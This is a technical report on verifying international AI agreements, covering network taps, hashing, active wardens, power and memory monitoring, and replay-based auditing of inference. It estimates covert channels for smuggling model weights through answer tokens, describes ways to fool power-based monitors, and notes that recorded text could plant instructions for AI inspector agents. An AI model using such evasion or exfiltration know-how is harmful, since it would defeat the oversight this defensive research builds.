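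| Hash processor | Inspector | The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic |
| Re-timer for hashes | Host | The inspector's hash processor compares what it sent with what the re-timer passed on |
| Optical splitters and isolators | Both | Both examine the parts, which contain no electronics |

### How much traffic should one hash cover?

The parties have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The host has to keep track of which answers each hash covers, because if the inspector challenges the first hash, the host must supply both requests and reproduce exactly those 150 packets.

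Using small groups of packets reduces the computation needed to replay a challenge but produces more hashes to store. In the most wasteful case, with a separate hash for each token, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The host would also have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic. Hard drives for the host's share would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. With 100 packets per hash, the inspector would need to store only 2 petabytes of hashes.

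Very small groups also endanger the host's secrets. A typical model has a vocabulary of only about 200,000 tokens, so if a hash covered a single token in a predictable message, the inspector could find the token by trying them all. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a determined inspector could compute 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, and that only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence. The longest sequence such an inspector could guess would then be about

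log₁₀₀₀(5.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 7 tokens

They suggest at least ten tokens per message, or simply more packets per hash. At 100 packets per hash, the problem disappears.

### Glass in place of a trusted chip

A passive optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. Another type is a small piece of etched glass. Neither contains transistors or software. An optical isolator, which is also passive, lets light through in only one direction.

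The device uses these parts to let each side check the other's electronics. A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes sends one copy to the inspector and one to the host. The host has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes on its own processor and compare the two sets. If they match, the inspector has received exactly the bits it was supposed to. Isolators prevent the host from using its connection to interfere with the inspector's copy.

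A dishonest host could use its re-timer to change the hashes. Following a principle Cankaya calls "watching the watchers", a second splitter therefore returns a copy of the re-timer's output to the inspector's hash processor, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent.

The hash processor may still have hidden functions, a possibility warhead engineers could never rule out. But if a hidden function changes the output, the host will see a mismatch.

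Each side still needs a processor that it trusts. Even a receiver that only turns light into bits contains a complicated signal processor, and Cankaya writes that securing the supply of such chips takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one country has to trust them. The United States and China could probably manage this, but smaller parties might have to rely on an ally's chips. FPGAs reduce the problem somewhat, because a saboteur in the factory cannot know which circuit the buyer will later load.

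Comparison also reveals a leak only once it has happened. The host's protection therefore depends partly on the inspector's fear of getting caught.

It is also unclear how a processor should report a mismatch. The inspector's electronics inside the building are allowed to send out only hashes, but they need some way to raise an alarm if the warden uses a wrong number. That alarm could become another channel for leaking information, and it is useless if the host can block it. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open research questions.

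### Random numbers that neither side controls

The warden needs random numbers for the header fields that have to stay unpredictable. If either the host or the inspector supplied them alone, that side could hide information in them. The two sides can instead use a coin-flip protocol, in which both contribute a number and neither can control the result.

The protocol combines the two numbers with an operation called XOR, which compares them bit by bit and gives 0 where the bits are the same and 1 where they differ. Suppose the host's device picks 1011 and the inspector's device picks 0110:

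1011 XOR 0110 = 1101

The warden would write 1101 into the header. To get 0000 instead, the host would have had to pick 0110, the same number as the inspector. To prevent this, each device first sends the other a commitment to its number, and they reveal the numbers only after both commitments have arrived, when it is too late to change them. As long as one device picks at random, all 16 results are equally likely, whatever the other device does. Real fields are longer (a TCP connection, the usual kind on the internet, starts with a 32-bit number), but the procedure is the same.

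The two devices prepare large batches of numbers in advance so that no packet has to wait for a coin flip. The warden uses the numbers in strict order, so both devices can work out which number should appear in each field. They monitor the warden's output through splitters and can detect immediately if it has used a different number.

Earlier active wardens did not need any of this, because a single owner ran and trusted them. Cankaya and colleagues add coin flips and splitters to a warden so that rivals can share it.

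### How much could still get out?

Cankaya and colleagues discuss three kinds of covert channel that would remain in outgoing traffic, and the largest by far is in the model's answers.

The warden cannot rewrite an answer without changing what the user reads, so the inspector has to use replay to confirm that the declared model produced it. But a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Rounding then changes the last digits, which occasionally changes which token the model outputs. If the inspector allowed no differences, honest hosts would sometimes fail the check. The inspector therefore has to accept some deviation, and a dishonest host could hide information within that tolerance.

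Their estimate of the hidden capacity is about 0.1 bit per token. It comes from tests of a replay check on one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens allows at most about 17 bits per token, and the check left less than 0.5 per cent of that. They then assume 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bit = 40 Mbit/s

At that rate, the host could send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. This is a worst case in which every GPU serves users at full speed and the host controls every answer. The figure also extends a test result from one model to a whole data centre, and a different model or a weaker check could allow a higher rate. Even a hundredth of that rate would be 400 kbit/s, but the aim is to keep the host's hidden output below kilobits per second. With present replay methods, the device cannot do its main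 job in a large inference cluster.

Exact replay would remove most of this capacity, because the inspector would not need to tolerate any deviation if the auditing environment could reproduce an answer bit for bit. Cankaya and colleagues cite research showing that inference is already exactly repeatable when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together are the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a large commercial model repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact replay would also require the host to record the exact conditions of every computation. Another option is to add a little noise to the model's probabilities, enough to mask the rounding differences without making the answers worse.

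Apparent failures could also carry information, because an inspector cannot easily tell a genuine breakdown from a staged one. Meta recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or roughly one per 50,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would then have about 96 failures a day. Cankaya and colleagues assume answers of up to 8,000 tokens and calculate at most 13 bits per failure:

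96 × 13 bits ≈ 1.2 kbit a day

This equals about 150 characters of plain text. The failure rate comes from training because they found no comparable figures for inference. A host that staged many more failures could send more, but the hashed records would show an unusual number of broken answers.

The third channel is the timing and order of packets. The host controls many connections at once, so the order in which their packets leave could carry far more information than the gaps within a single connection. Cankaya and colleagues would have the warden send a fixed number of packets per connection in each time window, always in the same order. The host could then control only the times at which connections open and close. They expect those times to carry much less information but do not estimate the amount.

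In his research note on network taps, Cankaya gives a rough estimate of 100 bits a second for the hidden capacity of north-south traffic after such restrictions. He presumably assumes that the replay problem has been solved, because his estimate is so far below 40 Mbit/s. At 100 bits a second, a page of 3,000 characters would take four minutes to send. He wants researchers to test the estimate on real traffic and calls it the most important unknown in judging whether north-south taps are enough by themselves.

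All these figures cover only the tapped cables. The design assumes that guards and physical barriers close every other way out of the building.

### From simulation to hardware

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hardware demonstration of the complete Secure Gateway Device. The team developed an earlier version, the "border patrol device", at a research event run by Apart Research, and simulated it in Python. The simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at full output would need about 320 Gbit/s, about 8,000 times as much. The simulation can show that the steps fit together, but it is not evidence of the device's speed or resistance to tampering.

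Cankaya and colleagues are optimistic about speed because of existing components. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. An FPGA-based network card from the German company Infodas is approved for classified German, EU and NATO networks. In 2020, researchers built an active warden from a programmable network switch that could track 200,000 connections. Cankaya and colleagues also calculate that the hashing circuits for about 410 Gbit/s would use only 13 per cent of an FPGA that costs about $4,000.

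Some of these precedents are weaker than they look. Traders may want to hide what they do, but unlike an AI host, they don't own the network being tapped or the building where the taps are. Cankaya and colleagues describe hardware hashing as already in use in such settings, but Cankaya writes in his working paper that he knows of no commercial product that hashes network traffic on an FPGA at the required speed. He adds that nobody has yet built an active warden directly into an FPGA's circuits, which he thinks a treaty would probably require.

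Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has published the most detailed tests of the hashing step. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the firm tried to hash a 400 Gbit/s link on a server with 32 processor cores, while a second machine generated the traffic. Two of the three families of algorithm kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but none did when they were 512 bytes or less. The one-word messages in the design of Cankaya and colleagues are about 200 bytes long, so they fall in the range where none kept up, although a host could put several of them into one packet.

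The results are less encouraging for the splitter design than the headline speed suggests. The two faster families, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. Amodo sees this as a possible advantage, because only the inspector's hardware could then produce a valid fingerprint. But in the splitter design the host has to recompute every hash, so it would need the key too, and neither algorithm was made to resist a cheat who knows the key. The third algorithm, BLAKE3, works without a key but kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

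Amodo also tried a network card with built-in processors, which would take up much less space than a server. It reached only about 162 Gbit/s because the data had to pass through its memory twice, and Amodo concluded that this approach was not viable. A server for every link might be acceptable at the edge of a building, where a few links carry all the traffic, but not for the 10,000 or more links that some verification plans would monitor. Amodo expects such plans to need FPGAs or custom chips, and has left an FPGA prototype for future work. For Amodo, the most important open question is which data to hash and how to define them so that the host can reproduce them exactly.

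The firm is also investigating whether passive splitters work on the fastest links inside a data centre. A splitter divides the light, so each receiver gets a weaker signal, and the fastest links can tolerate little signal loss. Whether inspectors can add east-west taps quickly and at a reasonable cost depends largely on the result.

Two related efforts involve real AI hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot, still in preparation, that combines network taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Amodo has also built a prototype that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Such a limit could allow inference while making large-scale training impractical, but it does not record the traffic.

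*Fides*, an open-source project, provides another packet-hashing tap for inference, also only in software. Its developers report that Amodo has graded 17 areas of engineering work needed for taps and replay, and found four active, six not started and seven not on track. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists assuring both sides that a tap is correctly installed among the areas not on track. Adversarial testing of the replay system had not begun.

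Lucid Computing plans an 18-month project in which an independent team will attack verification equipment on 16 GPUs at a government-funded research institute. It plans to publish the results even if the equipment fails. The project's first set-up relies on trusted execution environments and records statistics about network traffic rather than its contents, so it will not test the Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration of their own device could start with one AI server, one FPGA-based gateway and one server for the replay.

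## What can power sensors and memory checks add?

The Secure Gateway Device records only the traffic that enters or leaves the building, so a host could still run undeclared work and keep the results inside. That work would use electricity and take up memory, and an inspector can try to measure both.

The simplest power sensor for an AI chip is a coil clamped around its supply cable. A change in the cable's current induces a small voltage in the coil. The coil contains no transistors or software, so both sides can take it apart, as they can with the optical splitters in a network tap. It never handles a readable request or a model weight, and nobody has to modify the chip to install it.

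Chips also report their own power use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) warns that the host's software reads those internal counters and could invent the values or replay old ones from permitted work.

The instrument also needs equipment to turn the coil's voltage into numbers and analyse them, and both sides still have to certify and authenticate that equipment.

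### What might the readings give away?

A sensor can record information about data it never touches. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from computers to recover the structure and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. These attacks don't show that a coil on a supply cable reveals as much, but a host that demands "total" confidence would want to limit what the inspector receives.

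The parties could agree on a much slower sensor, which would record less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million samples a second, but their results hardly changed when they reduced the rate by a factor of 256. The parties could also put the analysis behind an information barrier and release only an alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also envisages confidential analysis of sensor data. The experiments so far have tested how well the readings expose hidden work, but not how much else they reveal.

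### How much work did the chip do?

Every operation costs energy, so a power meter seems to offer a way to count operations. In simplified form, the energy a chip uses is

E = r × C + E₀

Here C is the number of operations, r the average energy per operation, and E₀ the energy for everything else, such as idling. The meter measures only E, so the same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

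Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty leaves room for. On Nvidia's A100 chip, an operation in the declared number format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the data. The cheapest hidden operation cost about 0.51. If the inspector has to accept any value in the declared range, each declared operation could leave enough unexplained energy for

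(2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden operations

Hidden work also takes time on the chip, which sets a second limit. With both limits and the uncertainty about idle power, the worst case was hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than the declared one. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, and because the operations that used the least energy were multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful. But in actual runs, Kimpson and colleagues fitted in hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity without using more energy than honest work could have.

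A power meter is more useful if the inspector can also replay the declared work and measure the energy it uses. This lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. If the clock speed is unknown, the bound stays at about 1, and nobody yet has a deployable way to observe it independently. The lowest figure, 0.059, also requires assumptions about the kind of work the host would want to hide.

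### A model that knows only permitted work

The way a chip's current changes over time can also indicate what kind of work it is doing. In training, each update of the model's weights leaves a recognisable electrical trace. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads on a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. It was less reliable when the host disguised training in an unfamiliar way. Against the most difficult disguise, it detected training in 48 to 88 per cent of cases, and an extra rule aimed at the weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

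An inspector who trains software on examples of cheating has to anticipate how the host will cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested software trained only on permitted work, which consisted of idling, reading prompts and generating answers. He clamped a coil to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current.

The software divided the recording into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that capture the shape of the signal but not its strength. It scored how unusual each window was compared with recordings of permitted work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the windows in a separate set of permitted recordings would exceed it. For continuous monitoring, a new window started every second, and an alarm began when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

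The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

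The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. There were no alarms in that half hour, though such a short test is statistically compatible with up to about six false alarms an hour. The disguises Kimpson tested also did not adapt to the detector, and they did not include the one that had caused the most trouble in earlier studies.

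An alarm means only that the current does not match the declared work. When the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor's alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. That is correct if the host must declare all work, but the inspector still has to find out what caused the alarm.

### Who can vouch for the reference recording?

The inspector has to record permitted work on the host's chip while the host controls what the chip is doing. If those recordings are incomplete or the host has manipulated them, the comparison is useless. Kimpson tested both cases.

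If the reference is incomplete, the inspector can usually tell that something is wrong. When the reference covered only answer generation, the monitor was useless because it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

Other faults give the inspector no warning. In one test, idling was missing from the recordings used to teach the software what was normal, but present in those used to set the threshold. Idling therefore looked very unusual, and the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It raised no alarms on declared work either, so the inspector would have seen the same results as from a perfect monitor and an honest host. An inspector could make this mistake even if the host didn't cheat. A host could also deliberately cause a similar failure by running training during the reference recording, and a small share of training can be enough.

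The inspector can test for this by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of this training, while the silent one flagged only 0.17 per cent. The test isn't conclusive, because in another case the monitor recognised ordinary training almost every time but missed a form of hidden training whose current was closer to that of the declared work.

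Kimpson compares the reference with the template in warhead verification, which also depends on a genuine reference item. Inspectors can choose that item at random from deployed missiles, but there is no obvious equivalent for a GPU. Kimpson wants inspectors to witness the recording under conditions in which the host can't train, but they would then need another way to know what the chip is doing. They would need it only during the recording, so they could perhaps replay all the work from those hours instead of a sample.

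Recording references in a single session would not be enough, though. In an exploratory check, references recorded in about four minutes on one day wrongly flagged an average of 29 per cent of honest answer generation from other days.

### From one GPU to a cluster

Kimpson's experiment used one chip and an AI model with 168 million weights. A model with a trillion weights would be about 6,000 times larger. The coil missed the part of the current that reaches the chip through its slot in the server, and he did not test one coil on several chips. A company that serves many models would have to record every kind of work it declares. If 100,000 chips each had a sensor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

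Inspectors could instead install one meter for the whole building. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts and needs only two readings a second. In five-minute observations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Runs using the most effective disguise escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day's monitoring exposed at least 87 per cent of them. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

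These detection rates come entirely from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the meter detects a regular rhythm, so work other than training would trigger it if it had a similar cycle.

### Questions with a time limit

Unlike a network tap, which records data in motion, a memory challenge checks the data a machine is holding. One of the two uses Cankaya describes is testing a host's claim that a server holds a certain model. The inspector's device can request an unpredictable piece of the model and time the answer. A server reads its own working memory in about 100 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server, so a late answer suggests that the data were elsewhere. Because the answer contains the host's secrets, the inspector would receive only a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the answer without revealing it.

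The second use is to show that nothing else is in memory. The inspector has the host fill the machine with random-looking data, then asks for pieces at unpredictable positions. If the machine can return any piece on time, it has no room left for a hidden model or the results of undeclared work. The host reveals nothing secret in its answers, and the inspector does not have to trust the host's hardware, because only correct and timely answers count.

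Sending enough random data to fill a whole rack, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a fast link. Amodo Design's samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, therefore uses a published method in which the machine computes the data from a short random seed. Each value L(n) is a hash of its position n and of some earlier values:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

The machine can't produce a later value without first computing the earlier values it depends on. In Amodo's calculation, the machine has one millisecond to answer, enough time for its main processor to compute about 40,900 hashes. Reconstructing a missing value would take at least 65,536, so an answer that arrives on time must come from memory. This reasoning requires the inspector to know how fast the host's equipment can compute hashes.

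Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and wiped an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured how fast a server with H200 chips could generate the data. From these speeds, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. This estimate corrects Amodo's first calculation, which left out part of the security requirement.

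Disks take much longer to fill. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, so the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than a day. Amodo plans to test whether it can fill several drives at once.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a cluster. All connected machines would have to be full at the same moment, or the host could move data from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not worked out how to wipe it. The wiping program also needs some memory, which Amodo expects to keep below one gigabyte. That is far too little to hold a frontier model but plenty for a short, valuable result. The length of the questioning phase is still unknown. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can use timing to tell one server's memory from another's. He treats memory checks as an optional addition to network taps.

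### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Suppliers that one side does not trust |
| Network taps | Unsolved technical, logistical and security problems |
| Analogue sensors | Need separate trusted computers to analyse the evidence |
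| Whistleblower programmes | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Staff may be able to lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Other countries can hardly check the findings |

The third layer combines sensors with trusted computers. The computers would replay samples of the declared work to check the declarations, while the sensors would show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. The A100 results support this combination, since a power reading was weak evidence until the inspector could also replay the work. Memory checks could support the taps and sensors by limiting what the host can store between declared tasks, though they are not a separate layer in this scheme.

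Different kinds of evidence help because a host has to defeat all of them at once. If three layers each had a 70 per cent chance of detecting a violation (an invented figure), and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would detect it is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

Adding layers helps less if they share a weakness. Taps and sensors both produce records that trusted computers have to analyse, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies do not depend on those computers, and they could also start work sooner. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

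## How can recorded AI work be examined without disclosing it?

With a network tap, the inspector has a long list of hashes and the host has the data behind them. The list is useful only if somebody can later examine the data behind a few of the hashes and check that it came from permitted work. In warhead inspections the secret was a radiation measurement of one object, whereas in a cluster it is a customer's conversation. The check also requires the model's weights, because it involves running the host's model again.

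Cankaya describes two ways to examine recorded AI work without disclosing it. In "plan A", the host's records go into the auditing environment, which releases only an agreed verdict. In "plan B", the host keeps its data private and sends the inspector a cryptographic proof.

### From a hash to a verdict

Suppose the inspector picks hash number 5,000. The inspector knows when the hash arrived but not what it covers, and it might cover parts of two different files. The host therefore keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which object. For example, an entry might read "hashes 4,990 to 5,020 are the answer to request 812".

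The host can give the inspector a public version of the manifest that contains only such labels. The inspector can use them to choose what to challenge, for example answers but not file downloads. The private version, which also holds the text and technical details, stays in the building. The inspector doesn't have to trust the labels, because the auditing environment checks them.

In Cankaya's reference design, the challenge then goes through seven steps:

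1. The inspector sends the challenge into the auditing environment over a one-way fibre. The sending device has no receiver and the receiving device has no laser. Splitters let the host watch for light travelling in the wrong direction.
2. The host supplies the recorded data, the manifest entries, and the facts needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three small clusters receive identical copies. The host relies on one, the inspector on another, and a third party on the last. Each has its own supply chain, hardware, software and isolated enclosure.
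4. Each cluster hashes the data, compares the result with the challenged hash, and reassembles the packets into requests, answers and files.
5. Each cluster runs the declared computation again and checks whether it produces the recorded output.
6. Each cluster screens the work against the rules, for instance by checking whether the model is on an approved list.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the result leaves through a re-timer like the one on the network tap, and both sides receive a copy.

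The released result is very short, and the inspector never sees the text. If the clusters find nothing wrong, the result might contain only the challenged hashes. If they find a violation, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The host has to keep the data for an agreed time, during which the inspector can challenge the same records again with better screening software. A host that disguises forbidden work therefore has to avoid detection by future software as well as today's.

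Screening is the hardest step to define, because it can require a judgement about what a conversation was for. Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents" to do it. In a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude read measurements such as power use and memory, then classified the work as training or inference. *Agentic Witnessing* has an AI auditor read private files and answer only true, false, unsure or error. Neither project shows that an agent can judge the purpose of a conversation when the host is trying to mislead it. The recorded text could also contain instructions aimed at the agent, and Cankaya lists resistance to such instructions as an open research question. The agent does not have to catch every violation, but it must catch enough of them and raise few false alarms.

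### What if the verdict is not clean?

The host fails the challenge if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the hash. No replay is necessary in either case, because the host agreed to keep the data.

If the data match but the replay gives a different output, the cause is less clear. The host may have declared the wrong model or done different work from what it claimed, or there may have been a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate.

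In the third case, the clusters disagree. Nothing leaves the environment, and the disagreement leads to an investigation. The third party's cluster cannot outvote the other two, because Cankaya requires agreement before any release. A host could therefore block an unfavourable verdict by making its own cluster disagree, but not unnoticed. The inspector could also provoke a disagreement to leak one bit, so disagreements have to count towards the agreed limit on faults.

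The auditing environment still exists only as a design. Cankaya leaves open how to install and power each party's machines, and which device should supply the data that the splitters copy.

### A fast machine that never receives the expected answer

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore splits each party's cluster in two. A small processor built for security, the "instructor", handles the claims and comparisons. An ordinary AI chip, the "executor", does the heavy computing, and nobody has to trust its results.

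The instructor gives the executor the inputs but withholds the host's claimed result. Suppose the host claims that 127 × 243 = 30,861. The instructor sends only "127 × 243" and compares the executor's answer with the claim. If the executor also received 30,861, a compromised chip could return it without calculating anything. In Cankaya's example, the inputs are the model and the text of a conversation, and the withheld result is a set of internal values that the host recorded when the model produced that text.

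The method protects the inspector from a chip that confirms false claims, but it does not protect the host's secrets, because the executor handles readable weights and text. The host relies on the enclosure, and on seeing every output before it leaves, to protect those secrets.

The closest precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, a research design in which a small "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results agree. The prototype sentry is 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough for engineers to prove properties of it mathematically. But TrustGuard assumes a single sentry that its owner trusts, and an inspection would need one for each party.

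### Why does the same computation give different answers?

Replay is complicated because a computer doesn't always give the same result for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial AI services can answer the same question differently even when the user turns off all deliberate randomness.

The reason is rounding. A computer that keeps only four significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which it rounds up to 1,001.

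A GPU splits long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition depends on the split. The split varies with the type of chip, the software version, and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). The batch size changes from moment to moment with the number of users.

When two possible next words have almost the same score, rounding can determine which one is chosen, and that choice can change every word after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one question through the same model and software produced 80 different answers.

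Rounding gives a host room to hide information, and it could also cause honest clusters with different chips to keep producing mismatched results in the auditing environment.

### Replay with a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues accept that small differences will occur and measure whether they are small enough. Their method relies on a common way for AI systems to choose words. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an inspector who has the seed can generate the same numbers.

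Suppose the host's answer contains the word "warm". In the inspector's replay, "hot" comes first with a total of 7.303 and "warm" second with 7.302 (invented figures). Rounding could easily cause this gap of 0.001. If the host had sent "fish", with a total of 2.1, the gap would be 5.2, too large for rounding to cause. The method, Token-DiFR, averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the usual range in honest runs.

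With the same seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well the method detects a host that secretly stores each of the declared model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. About 300 tokens were enough to tell the two versions apart almost perfectly. Compressing only the model's temporary memory, a milder change, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

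The method was weaker when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. For the largest of the three models, honest results then varied so much that the basic score missed the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in randomness. The method worked well again when the inspector used the same type of chip and software as the host.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values in compressed form. It needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But a match shows only that the declared model would have had these internal values when given this text. A host could write any text, run the model on it afterwards and record matching values. An inspector looking for hidden messages therefore also needs the check on word choice.

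Both checks take less computing time than the original work. The inspector's computer already has the full answer, so it can process all the words at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them one by one.

### How much can hide inside the tolerance?

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the same idea to limit how much information can be hidden in a model's answers. They consider a hacker who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary answers, but the calculation is the same for a host that smuggles out the results of undeclared work.

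At each position in the answer, the check accepts some set of tokens. If the set contains A tokens, the choice between them can carry at most

log₂ A bits

When only one token is acceptable, the sender has no choice and can convey nothing. A choice between two tokens can convey one bit, and a choice among four can convey two bits. In the experiments, rounding allowed more than one token at only about 2 per cent of token positions.

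The check sorts each token into one of three classes. A "safe" token is a plausible result of rounding. A "suspicious" token is not, but it is among the model's highest-scoring tokens (the top eight in the main result), so it carries at most three bits of information. A "dangerous" token meets neither condition, and the calculation assumes it carries as much information as the whole vocabulary allows.

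For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the hidden capacity to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, so smuggling takes more than 200 times as long. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a one-terabyte model that an attacker could steal in about a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days to steal with it. They give inconsistent rates of false alarms, below 1 in 100 in the abstract and 1 in 10,000 in the list of contributions. The difference would matter a great deal to an inspector who runs thousands of checks a day.

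Even with the reduction to 0.5 per cent, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak an estimated 40 megabits a second. This 200-fold slowdown is a strong defence for a small cluster, but not for one that produces hundreds of millions of tokens a second.

The experiments used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Rinberg and colleagues say it is unknown how much capacity an attacker could gain by searching for prompts with many near-ties. They also assume that the checking server is honest, that nobody can alter the logs, and that the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check. A company can try to meet these conditions internally, but between rivals the network tap and the auditing environment have to ensure them.

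### Can replay be exact?

Much of the variation that these methods tolerate may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of it isn't random and only looks that way to outsiders who don't know the conditions. To repeat a computation down to the last bit, the inspector's side needs five facts:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
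- how the host divided the model among its chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change while a model is in service, so the host mainly has to log one extra whole number for each step. The host doesn't have to slow its system down, whereas Cankaya estimates that Thinking Machines Lab's software, which gives the same result for any batch size, reduces a system's output by about 20 per cent.

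The only true randomness in his tests came from a kind of addition in which parallel parts of the chip add their results to a total in whatever order they finish. Of the models he tried, only Kimi-K2-Thinking was affected as he ran it, and he traced the problem to a routine that unpacks compressed weights. For another model, switching to a different routine removed the problem.

The inspector doesn't need the host's type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. For one of the two main kinds of layer, the program matched every intermediate value on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the more complicated kind, the attention layer, it matched all 71 million values he compared on a 4,000-token text. This suits the auditing environment because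 a party could replay the host's work on a simpler processor that it already relies on.

Cankaya's program has considerable limits. Most leading models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. The program doesn't imitate these models yet, though Cankaya confirmed that several of them give repeatable results on GPUs. He didn't test training, which uses the unpredictable kind of addition more often. On newer Nvidia chips, short texts sometimes trigger secret Nvidia routines that the program cannot reproduce. The program is not optimised for speed.

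### Rounding as evidence

If rounding depends on the conditions under which a computation runs, it also gives evidence of them. Suppose a host declares that a chip processed eight requests together, but secretly added a ninth of its own. The ninth request can change the rounding in the other eight, and a replay with a batch of eight would then not match the original results.

This test has gaps. In Cankaya's experiments, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's newest software deliberately removes the effect of batch size. The host would then no longer need to log it, but the rounding would no longer reveal a hidden request. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that leaves such traces.

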